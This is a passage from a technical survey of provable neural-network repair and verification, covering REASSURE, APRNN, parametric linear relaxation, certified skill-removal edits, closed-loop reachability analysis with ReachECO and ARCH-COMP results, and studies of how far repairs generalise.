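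To confine the patch to the region, REASSURE builds a function $g$ that equals 1 inside and falls steeply to 0 just outside. It then adds

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + Kg - K) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p + Kg - K),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as $|p|$ anywhere. Inside the region $g = 1$, so $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p) = p$. Where $g = 0$, neither unit receives a positive input and $h = 0$. The repaired network has no jumps.

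On a simplified aircraft network with 87 faulty regions, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. REASSURE's patches added an average of 66 parameters per region, about 5,700 in total, to a network that began with around 3,000.

Strictly local repairs also generalise little. Fu and Li repaired a handwritten-digit classifier on 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified images from its 10,000-image test set, which raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% respectively. These gains equal the share of test images repaired, so the patches seem to have corrected those images and almost nothing else. For large image classifiers, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer, which keeps it small but gives up the guarantee that outputs for distant inputs stay unchanged.

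*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a method that adds no units. APRNN changes the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones. To keep the problem linear, it requires every unit to stay on or stay off at each repaired input. In the paper's example, the network computes $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5$ for negative inputs, which gives 0.25 at $x = -1.5$ and −0.25 at $x = -0.5$. Both outputs should be within 0.1 of zero. Changing the weight from −1 to −0.4 and the final constant from −0.5 to −0.2 gives 0.1 and −0.1, and the unit stays on at both inputs.

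To repair a network on a whole set of inputs, APRNN requires each unit to have the same state at every corner of the set. The network is then linear on the set, so checking the corners is enough. The method suits sets with few corners. A box over the five inputs of an aircraft network has 32 corners, while a box over the 784 pixels of a digit image has $2^{784}$.

Listing corners is unnecessary in the method of Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024). They compute bounds on the outputs, as a verifier does, but keep the weights as unknowns. If an input lies in $[l, u]$ and its weight is $w$, then any $v$ with

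$$v \ge l\,w \quad \text{and} \quad v \ge u\,w$$

is an upper bound on the product, and both conditions are linear in $w$. Similar conditions carry the bounds through the units. In later layers the bounds themselves depend on unknowns, so the method fixes the weights there and changes only the constants. A linear program then finds the smallest change that puts the output bounds inside the permitted set.

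The drawback is that the bounds can be loose, as they are in verification, so the repair may change the network more than necessary. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur's example network can be made to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 on $[0.5, 1.5]$ by lowering the first unit's weight from 1 to 0.8, even without decoupling. The relaxed bounds are too loose to prove this, because they combine the first unit's smallest output, at $x = 0.5$, with the second unit's largest, at $x = 1.5$, which gives an impossible output of 0.1. The smallest change that brings the relaxed bounds within the required range lowers the first weight to 0.4, lowers the second unit's weight to 2/3 so that the unit never switches on, and shifts the output by −0.2. The total change is 1.13 instead of 0.2.

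The method nevertheless outperformed two alternatives on problems from the 2022 verification competition. In all 423 cases, Tao and Thakur edited a network to satisfy a property it had violated, taking no more than 45 seconds each time. Fine-tuning with a verifier in the loop solved 185 of these cases, and APRNN combined with a verifier in a similar way solved 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, Tao and Thakur's method solved 62 of 66 cases, fine-tuning solved 45 and APRNN solved 48.

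| Method | Sets it can cover | If it finds no repair, does none exist? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled network | Points, lines, planes | Yes, for the chosen layer of the decoupled network | Twice the weights, and jumps in the output |
| Retraining on unsafe regions | Low-dimensional boxes in full | No | May never finish, and exact analysis can take exponential time |
| REASSURE | Linear regions around faulty inputs | Disputed | ReLU networks only, and new units for every region |
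| APRNN | Sets with few corners | No | Forces the network to be linear on each set |
| Parametric linear relaxation | Sets of any dimension with flat faces | No | May change the weights more than necessary |

The "disputed" entry refers to Fu and Li's theorems that REASSURE always finds a repair and that the repair is always correct. Tao and Thakur write that the APRNN paper refutes both.

### Removing one skill and keeping another

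The methods so far make a network give a right answer or avoid a wrong one. Some edits have a different purpose, which is to remove an ability, such as knowledge of how to do something dangerous, and leave other abilities intact. Engineers usually check such edits by testing. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove their effects instead. In their setting a network has one output for each skill, and a positive value means that the skill is active. An edited network $g$ has lost skill A on a region $R$ if

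$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in R,$$

and it has preserved skill B if $g_B$ is still positive wherever it should be and not positive elsewhere. A solver or a bounding method proves these statements, then finds how far the region can grow before they fail.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that testing alone cannot do this. Their argument needs only three extra ReLU units, which compute

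$$\beta\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c + w) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - c - w)\big].$$

This function rises to a peak of height $\beta w$ at $x = c$ and is zero at distances greater than $w$ from $c$. For any finite set of test inputs, someone can place the peak in a gap between them, so that the skill survives there but no test detects it. The theorem covers any fixed procedure that only queries the network, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. It does not cover random testing, which can bound the size of a region where the skill survives but would almost certainly miss a small enough one.

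In one constructed case, an edit passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points, but the solver then found that the network still had the skill in a band 0.0006 wide. Such regions can also arise without being deliberately created. In three of 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, an edit passed every test but the skill remained in less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

The type of edit affects whether removing skill A also harms skill B. Switching off the units responsible for A left B unchanged when B did not use those units. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal values, weakened B more with each increase in strength. On a small transformer, no steering strength both removed A and preserved B.

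### Proofs for language models

The largest model with a certified edit in that work is a transformer with two layers. The proof shows that the edit removes skill A when the numbers that represent the input change by up to 0.0091, and preserves skill B when they change by up to 0.0079. Replacing a single token (a word or part of a word) changes these numbers by at least 2.94, over 300 times either limit, so the proof does not cover a reworded input. On an even smaller transformer with simplified components, an exact solver proved both claims for every possible sequence of six tokens.

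Provable editing can be used on larger language models, but for narrower properties. Tao and Thakur edited sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, so that small changes around a given input cannot alter the predicted sentiment. They changed only the last layers to keep this manageable. A year later, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) enforced exact constraints on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which generate text. The constraints apply to Integrated Gradients, a measure of how much each part of an input contributes to an output, not to the text the models write.

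None of these methods proves what a large language model will write over a range of prompts. More computing power would not be enough, because a proof also needs an exact rule for judging outputs. Uddin and colleagues used rules such as whether an input contains more "«" than "»", and they acknowledge that real harmful abilities may have no such rule.

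## Proving and repairing controllers over many steps

The repaired rocket controllers are proven to output only the thrusts that a rule allows in each state. That proof covers single outputs and doesn't show that the rocket lands. Each action changes the controller's next input, so a proof about the whole system has to cover the closed loop over many steps.

### Safe steps, unsafe run

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a cruise-control model with two state variables: the gap $p$ to the car in front and the relative speed $v$, which is negative when the gap is closing. Every 0.1 seconds the controller picks a relative acceleration $a$ between −100 and 100 m/s² and holds it until the next decision. (This is about ten times gravity, far beyond a real car.) One step gives

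$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a.$$

Under full braking, the car needs a gap of more than $v^2/200$ metres to avoid a collision. Suppose the gap is 16.5 m and closing at 50 m/s, and the controller does nothing for one step before braking fully.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Gap needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16.5 m | 50 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 11.5 m | 50 m/s | 12.5 m |
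| 0.2 s | 7.0 m | 40 m/s | 8.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 3.5 m | 30 m/s | 4.5 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.0 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | −0.5 m | 10 m/s | collision |

A one-step check detects no problem until 0.4 s, when no action can prevent the collision. The mistake was not braking at the start, five steps before the collision. Braking then would have stopped the car with 4 m to spare. From 0.1 s onward the car is in the **losing set**, the complement of the safe set, which contains all states from which failure is unavoidable.

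Testing every possible sequence of decisions is rarely feasible. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) point out in *RampoNN* that harmless-looking decisions can add up to a delayed failure, and that a control program with $k$ branches has up to $k^H$ sequences over $H$ steps. With three branches and 20 steps, there are up to about 3.5 billion sequences.

### Following a set around the loop

Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. It repeats four operations:

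1. Enclose all possible current states in a set $X_k$.
2. Bound the actions the controller can choose in $X_k$, using interval or relaxation methods.
3. Push the states and actions through the dynamics for one control period, which gives $X_{k+1}$.
4. Check that no state along the way is in the unsafe set $U$.

The fourth operation has to cover the time between decisions. For example, suppose two cars are 0.1 m apart and closing at 5 m/s, with full braking. After a 0.1 s step the gap is again 0.1 m, so both samples look safe, but halfway through the step the gap was −0.025 m, which means the cars had already touched.

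Kresse and colleagues write $\overline{\mathrm{Tube}}(X_k)$ for a set that surely contains every state visited during step $k$. A controller is certified safe for $H$ steps if

$$\bigcup_{k=0}^{H-1} \overline{\mathrm{Tube}}(X_k) \cap U = \emptyset.$$

For a differential equation, many tools compute the tube with a **Taylor model**, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The tool starts with a trial interval, substitutes both into the equation, and checks that the resulting error lies inside the trial interval. If it does, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the tool tries a wider interval.

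### How the error grows

An over-approximation at one step becomes the starting set for the next, so errors can compound. Suppose a controller steers an aircraft back by half its offset at each step, so that the offset $y$, in metres, becomes $y' = y + u$ with $u = -0.5\,y$. Starting from $[-1, 1]$, the true set halves at every step. A tool that computes separate intervals for $y$ and $u$ gets $[-1,1] + [-0.5,0.5] = [-1.5,1.5]$, because it doesn't track that $u$ always opposes $y$. After ten steps its interval reaches 58 m to either side, while the true offset is at most 1 mm.

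Tracking how the action depends on $y$ removes this error. If a relaxation bounds the network's action to within 0.05 m of $-0.5\,y$, the bound becomes $|y'| \le 0.5\,|y| + 0.05$, which converges to 0.1 m over repeated steps.

The shape of the enclosure matters too. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step and the tool encloses the result in an upright box each time, the box becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times wider per step. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide. Tools reduce this effect by using shapes that can rotate with the set, or by splitting the starting set into small pieces and analysing each separately.

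Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, measured the growth for a neural controller flying a simulated four-rotor drone by comparing the volume of the computed set with the volume covered by sampled runs. The median ratio was 1.9 at their basic horizon. At five times that horizon, the computed set became infinite in 42% of cases, and the median ratio for the rest was 18.6. Splitting the uncertain orientation angles into eight pieces lowered the long-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

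### Safety for all time

A finite computation can prove safety for all future steps if the reachable sets stop growing. When $X_{k+1} \subseteq X_k$, called a **fixed point**, every later step starts from states the tool has already analysed, so the same result applies. In the steering example, $[-1,1]$ leads to $[-0.55,0.55]$, which lies inside it, so one step proves that the offset never exceeds 1 m.

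A tool can miss a fixed point by starting from the wrong set. In the toy runway example with crosswind, the sets starting from $[-1,1]$ keep growing towards $[-2,2]$, in metres, and none contains the next. Starting from $[-2,2]$ gives $[-2,2]$ again, which completes the proof.

Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 theorem by Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, which shows that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Such a system can imitate a computer by using its continuous variables as unlimited memory, so a procedure that always decided whether the system reaches an unsafe state would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Practical tools can therefore answer "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified".

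### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of such tools, runs them on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the round for neural-network controllers, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The systems have two to 12 state variables, and the controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

The tools together settled 21 of the 23 benchmark instances, proving 14 and refuting 7. Eight of the 21 concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system and fix the pilot's choice of acceleration in advance, although the original problem leaves it open. The table shows some of the harder cases.

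| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
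| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |

Splitting the set of starting states explains much of the running time. CROWN-Reach split the drone's starting states into 1,024 pieces and the ordinary navigation controller's into 640. JuliaReach could prove the drone's property only after shrinking the range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its size.

The two unsolved instances are spacecraft docking and balancing a pole on a cart. In the docking task, the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Simulations look stable, but the reachable set CORA computes grows rapidly. The pole controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA proved the property for starting ranges 40% as wide as the originals. The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double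 pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

A proof makes assumptions about the controller's timing. The fourth tool, immrax, models a controller that reacts continuously instead of holding each action for a fixed period. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller brings the angle into the required range within half a second. With continuous feedback, immrax found a run that fails this requirement.

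### Reachable sets in training and planning

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture. Training one of them on sets of states instead of single points cut CORA's proof time by a factor of about 180. This suggests computing reachable sets during training, so that engineers don't have to train a controller, fail to certify it and start again.

Shen and Chou built a tool, DiffReach, for this purpose. It calculates how each weight of a network affects the size of the reachable set, and training can then reduce that size by gradient steps. The training loss has two terms:

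$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \log(1 + V),$$

where $V$ is the sum of the reachable set's widths over all steps and variables, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of keeping the set small. Early in training the sets are often huge, which makes the second term unstable, so the program starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon. Networks trained this way performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets.

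DiffReach represents each set as a linear function of shared variables plus an interval. A network verifier's upper and lower linear bounds take the same form if their slopes are equal, so DiffReach can pass sets between the controller and the dynamics without converting them to plain intervals, which would lose their dependence on the shared variables. In a test with six coupled drones and 72 state variables, it computed the reachable sets for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those covered by 100,000 sampled runs.

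The same calculation can guide a robot while it moves. A planner samples many action sequences, computes the reachable set of each, and penalises sequences whose set touches an obstacle or grows too large. It made about ten plans per second on a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. In simulation, it succeeded more often under large disturbances than a planner that used only the most likely prediction. The reachable sets are rigorous for the learned model of the block, but they contain the real block's motion only if the model's errors stay within the allowed uncertainty. Shen and Chou name contact between objects and long horizons as remaining difficulties.

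### A camera in the loop

Most of these proofs assume that the controller receives the true state. When a camera network estimates the state, the analysis also has to bound the estimate. A **perception contract** replaces the camera and network with a rule $M$ that lists, for each true state, the estimates the network might give. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the rule has to satisfy two conditions:

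- it contains the real network's estimates, at least over some range of surroundings;
- with $M$ in place of the network, the closed loop never leaves a chosen set $R$.

The runway example has this form. Its rule says that the estimate is within 0.5 m of the true offset, and $R$ is the strip within 2 m of the centre line. A more careful calculation allows a weaker rule. The next offset is at most $0.5\,|y| + 0.5\,|e| + 0.75$, which stays within 2 m whenever

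$$|e| \le 2.5 - |y|.$$

The camera can therefore be off by up to 2.5 m at the centre line and needs to be accurate to within 0.5 m only at the edge of the strip.

The second condition can be proved. Earlier studies built such contracts from data for lane keeping and used them to prove that the car stays in its lane. They checked the first condition only on recorded inputs and outputs, because the way the real perception system depends on its surroundings is too complex for a proof.

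Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, reverse the direction of the contract with a rule that takes the network's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller can then plan for every state in that set. A drone using this rule landed safely on its pad, while a baseline controller without it failed.

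The experimental taxiing system TaxiNet shows how an estimation error enters the dynamics. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the controller sets the steering angle once a second from the estimated offset $\hat{p}$ in metres and heading error $\hat{\theta}$ in degrees:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}.$$

If a contract limits the errors to 0.5 m and 2 degrees, the steering angle is off by at most $0.37 + 0.88 = 1.25$ degrees. Reachability analysis can treat the steering error as a bounded disturbance and ignore the camera.

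That study instead uses an image generator, as in the VNN-COMP taxiing benchmark, and analyses offsets up to 11 m and headings up to 30 degrees. To keep track of dependencies, it chains several copies of the generator, controller and dynamics into one network. Each step adds two inputs that describe the surroundings, so the verification problem soon becomes too large. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses the scene's geometry, rather than a learned generator, to calculate how much each pixel can change.

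Simulation gives a weaker result with fewer requirements. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet with random noise on every pixel. The aircraft started 5 m from the centre line, at a 10-degree angle to it, and taxied 100 m at 5 m/s. The test found that the aircraft did not meet the requirement of finishing within 1 m of the line with a probability of at least 90%. To estimate the distribution of the final offset to within ten percentage points at 99.9% confidence, the method needs $\ln(2/0.001)/(2 \cdot 0.1^2)$ runs, rounded up to 381. A contract for this camera would have to exclude such noise, or the aircraft would need a different controller.

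### ReachECO: from a failed proof to a repair

Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a method for dealing with controllers that fail verification. It uses the failed analysis to find where the controller must act differently. The method works on controllers that divide the state space into boxes, called policy cells, and choose one action for each cell. Kresse and colleagues trained their controllers by gradient descent, and the finished controllers run as circuits of small lookup tables. Because the action is constant within a cell, the tool doesn't need to over-approximate the controller.

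ReachECO first runs the forward analysis. If a set $B$ of states can become unsafe in the next step, the tool records a **repair obligation** $(B, 1)$, which requires finding a way to stay safe for one step from $B$. It tries other actions from $B$, and if none works, it goes back to the set that led to $B$ and looks for a way to stay safe for two steps from there. If that fails, it goes back another step and looks for a way to stay safe for three, and so on. Each action can lead to several new sets, so the search must find an action for which all the resulting sets are safe, then a safe next action for each of those sets, until it reaches the required number of steps.

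In the cruise-control example, the analysis first fails at 0.4 s. No action at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 s helps, but braking at the start, with five steps to cover, works. The repair therefore belongs in the cell for a gap of 16.5 m and a closing speed of 50 m/s.

Knowing the losing set makes this search much shorter. If the set already includes a gap of 11.5 m at 50 m/s, ReachECO can reject the first action without looking five steps ahead. The tool can also expand the losing set as it searches, by adding any set of states from which every available action leads into known losing states.

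Separate obligations can conflict. For example, two sets of states in the same cell must receive the same action, but one may require steering left and the other steering right. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe continuations it has found and passes them to a constraint solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies every obligation, preferring actions close to the original ones. If there is no solution, the search goes back another step for some of the conflicting obligations, so that the controller intervenes before the system enters that cell.

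The result is a patch,

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q,$$

where $g_q(x)$ is 1 if the state $x$ lies in cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. Outside the chosen cells the controller's output is exactly the same as before. Any change can alter which states the system reaches, so ReachECO repeats the forward analysis from the earliest affected step. The finished controller resembles a shield whose interventions engineers have computed in advance, and it needs no separate backup controller while it runs.

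### Three theorems and their conditions

**Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller with a horizon of $H$ steps, no run from the starting set becomes unsafe within those steps. If the analysis found a fixed point, no run ever becomes unsafe. This guarantee requires the computed tubes and successor sets to contain all true motions, so it depends on the system's equations being correct. In tasks with a goal region, the guarantee ends once the system enters that region.

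**Termination.** The procedure always stops and returns either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". The proof assumes finite numbers of starting boxes, cells, actions and steps, and a solver that finds a solution whenever one exists. Every new obligation rules out the controller that caused it, and only finitely many controllers are possible. Repair by fine-tuning on counterexamples has no such guarantee.

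ReachECO will return a certified controller if its search tries every action and some controller with the same cells and actions passes the tool's own safety test for the whole horizon. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and also prove that the search only needs to try the actions of one such controller. Both completeness results are relative to the over-approximation, so ReachECO can return "unknown" even when a safe repair exists.

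None of the theorems guarantees the smallest possible repair. Even for simple finite games, finding the smallest change to a strategy is NP-complete, so the solver stops optimising after 60 seconds and uses the best solution found by then.

### Cruise control, docking and a car among obstacles

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control networks. Before the repair, between 12% and 33% of 1,000 test runs ended in a collision. Afterwards none did, and in every case the analysis reached a fixed point, which proves safety for all time. For starting gaps below 30 m, the average time for repair and proof depended on what the tool knew about the losing set:

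| Information about safety | Time |
|---|---|
| Only that a collision is unsafe | 163 s |
| Losing states learned during the search | 29 s |
| Some losing states computed beforehand | 11 s |
| The exact losing set | 3 s |

The search took 5 s when it was restricted to full braking and still learned losing states. With starting gaps up to 100 m, the general search with 11 actions became infeasible without the exact losing set. It had to look at least 11 steps ahead, and 11 steps already allow up to 285 billion action sequences.

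For these larger gaps, the team also compared ReachECO with other repair methods.

| Method | Given the losing set? | Certified? | Time | States whose action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Fine-tuning with the verifier BBReach | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Fine-tuning with the verifier NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| REASSURE patches | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1% |
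| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Fine-tuning with STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

Fine-tuning changed far more of the controller, even though its training data included 100,000 safe transitions meant to preserve the old behaviour. The REASSURE patches changed the least, but the verifier could not handle the patched network, so nobody knows whether it is safe. The comparison is also uneven because REASSURE, NCubeV and STLGym started from a conventional network that collided in 12.7% of runs, a lower rate than that of most of the networks ReachECO repaired.

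STLGym is a trajectory-level method, meant to improve whole runs instead of single actions. It rewards the controller at each step according to the smallest gap so far in that run. In five training attempts, no saved version of the controller avoided every collision from starting points near the losing set. Other trajectory-level methods collect failing runs and retrain on corrected actions. A 2023 method by Lu and colleagues searches for alternative actions that would have prevented an observed failure, but its guarantee covers only that failure.

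**Docking.** ReachECO also certified three controllers for the docking task, on which the competition's tools had failed. It certified them from a larger starting region and for as long as docking takes, more than 850 steps. The team used its own controllers, which suit the method, rather than the competition's. One needed no change, and another needed changes in five cells. The third failed in 24% of runs from the starting region before it was repaired. The repair took about an hour and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

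The controller for the third task, Car2D, which steers a car among obstacles, caused no failure in 1,000 trial runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired and certified the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the trial runs almost never visited. The trials may have missed rare failures in those cells, or the original controller may have been safe and the alarm caused by over-approximation. The analysis does not show which, but the proof was worth such a small change.

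All three systems are small, with two, four and four state variables. The docking controller distinguishes up to 162 ranges for each variable, which makes about 690 million cells, and each added variable multiplies the total. ReachECO examines only the cells the system can reach, but their number also tends to rise steeply as variables are added. Kresse and colleagues call handling larger systems the most important open problem.

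## How repair changes behaviour beyond the repaired inputs

A proof about a repaired model covers the inputs in the repair set, but most of the inputs the model receives in use will be different. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, compare repair to medical treatment, which should cure the problem and leave the healthy parts alone.

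### Counting what a repair fixes and breaks

Let $f$ be the original model, $f'$ the repaired one, and $T$ a test set of $N$ inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$. The **repair rate** is the share of the original model's mistakes that the repaired model gets right:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{|\{x \in T : f(x) \ne y,\; f'(x) = y\}|}{|\{x \in T : f(x) \ne y\}|}.$$

The **negative flip rate** is the share of all test inputs on which a right answer becomes wrong:

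$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{|\{x \in T : f(x) = y,\; f'(x) \ne y\}|}{N}.$$

In the same notation, the drawdown on a set $S$ of dissimilar inputs is

$$\mathrm{Drawdown} = \mathrm{Acc}_S(f) - \mathrm{Acc}_S(f').$$

If the original model errs on a share $e$ of the test set, repair changes its test accuracy by $e \cdot \mathrm{RR} - \mathrm{NFR}$, where the repair rate $\mathrm{RR}$ is the share of those errors that are fixed and the negative flip rate $\mathrm{NFR}$ is the share of the test set that goes from right to wrong. With $e = 10\%$, a repair rate of 30% and a negative flip rate of 3%, the repair creates as many mistakes as it removes, so accuracy does not change. New mistakes can do more harm than old ones. For example, a doctor who knows where the old model fails will not expect the new failures.

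### Sixteen methods on the same five datasets

Developers of repair methods have usually tested them on different datasets, and sometimes on data that the repair had already used. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods with the same procedure on five image classifiers, ranging from an 8-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The study used half of each held-out set for repair and the other half for the final test, and selected the best repaired model on separate validation data. It ran each method three times.

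Model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, often on altered data. Neuron-level methods search for the neurons that cause the failures and adjust their weights. Layer-level methods use solvers or verifiers to change part of the network.

| Type of method | Number of methods | Mean repair rate | Mean relative change in accuracy | Mean negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
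| Neuron-level | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

(The study's printed formula for the repair rate divides by $N$, but its figures fit only the definition above. One method reaches about 74% on the digit reader, which was wrong on just 2.1% of its inputs.)

None of the test inputs were used in the repair, so these rates show that repairs can fix failures nobody pointed out. But they are weak evidence that a method has learned what caused the failures. On CIFAR-10S, a set of colour and grey pictures, the method Editable Training fixed 36% of the mistakes and introduced mistakes on about 12% of all test inputs. The original network was wrong on 34% of the inputs, so the gains and losses almost cancelled. Retraining an ordinary network from a new random start also removes some mistakes and adds others.

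The averages also mix easy and hard cases, because each method counts only on the datasets where it worked. The method with the 74% repair rate, Apricot, managed 2.6% on CIFAR-10S. On ImageNet, 7 of the 16 methods were unusable:

- Apricot, Editable Training and HybridRepair lowered accuracy by more than 10%.
- 3M-DNN ran out of memory.
- REASSURE needs three consecutive fully connected layers, and VERE needs such layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.
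- NeuRecover needs earlier versions of the model from its training, which were not available.

Only FSGMix, GenMuNN and VERE did not lower accuracy on any dataset where they were run. For GenMuNN, this was largely because it repaired nothing on four of the five datasets. VERE was run only on CIFAR-10, where it fixed 0.5% of the mistakes. In 11 of the 63 combinations of method and dataset, repair fixed more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used model-level methods.

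You et al. also measured fairness between groups and resistance to adversarial changes. No method did best at fixing mistakes while preserving everything else. HUDD, which gave some of the largest accuracy gains, made networks easier to attack on every dataset. On a dataset of faces, 3M-DNN increased measured unfairness by 44%, while INNER reduced it by 34%. Combining the outputs of the original and repaired networks, for instance by averaging their confidence scores, reduced such damage in the case the study describes in detail.

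The repair and test halves come from the same source, so the study measures generalisation when $p^* = p_0$. It does not show how a repaired network would behave with another camera or in another season.

### Repairs for one attack or one kind of weather

A harder test is to repair a network for one kind of input change and try it on another. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) did this with adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that make the network err. The tool does not change the weights. It records how each unit responds to ordinary and attacked inputs, picks units that respond differently, and moves their values towards those typical of ordinary inputs. The table shows a digit classifier's accuracy in percent under six standard attacks.

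| Repair built for | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square | SIT | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no repair) | 5.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 53.3 | 97.7 |
| FGSM | 73.1 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 73.1 | 97.1 |
| SPSA | 71.2 | 72.5 | 87.5 | 25.2 | 27.6 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| Square | 9.0 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 69.4 | 97.6 |

The repair for FGSM works just as well against PGD, even though it used no PGD examples. The repair for Square does almost nothing against FGSM, PGD or SPSA, but it helps against APGD-DLR. The repair for SPSA makes the network more vulnerable to APGD-DLR and Square. Transfer therefore depends on whether two attacks exploit the same weakness, and an engineer who tested only FGSM and PGD would conclude that repairs transfer very well. On a larger network for colour images, the FGSM repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.5 points.

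Noise, blur and weather are closer to the conditions a runway camera operates in. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, repair image classifiers for 15 such corruptions. The method maps the image regions that led to the network's answer. It trains the network until its map for a corrupted image resembles the original network's map for the clean one, then fine-tunes the network on both kinds of image and repeats. The training images are corrupted at a medium level, while the tests use five levels.

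On small colour pictures, *AR2* reduced the average corruption error from 94.2 to 30.4, on a scale where 100 is the error of a reference network. The best competing method averaged 40.5. For fog, *AR2* reduced the error from 38.5 to 20.5. These results, like the smaller gains from the provable fog repair described earlier, support generalisation to new pictures and new severities of a known corruption. But *AR2* produces 15 separate networks, one per corruption, whereas each competitor produced a single network. The *AR2* average therefore applies only if something selects the right network for each picture.

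The repairs also affect corruptions they were not built for. On ImageNet pictures, the repaired network did no worse than the original in 138 of the 210 pairings of a repair with a different corruption. It did worse in the other 72, so a network repaired for one corruption, such as fog, needs to be retested on others, such as snow.

### A fairness proof for 100 people

The strongest evidence that a provable repair can generalise comes from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks give yes-or-no answers about people, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. An answer is unfair if it changes when only a protected attribute changes, such as gender, race or age. Let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contain every version of person $x$ with a different value of that attribute, and let an output of at least 0 mean "yes". For each of 100 people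 from the training data, the repaired network has to satisfy

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} f'(x') \ge 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} f'(x') < 0.$$

The method, ProF, first trains the network to narrow the bounds on its internal values over each set $\mathcal{S}(x)$, so that the attribute has less influence. A solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that provably makes the network satisfy the condition for all 100 people. The table gives average rates of unfair answers over nine combinations of dataset and attribute.

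| Inputs | Before repair | After ProF | After the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 repaired people | 9.22% | 0% | 2.78% |
| Full datasets | 10.56% | 0.43% | 3.02% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 1.31% |

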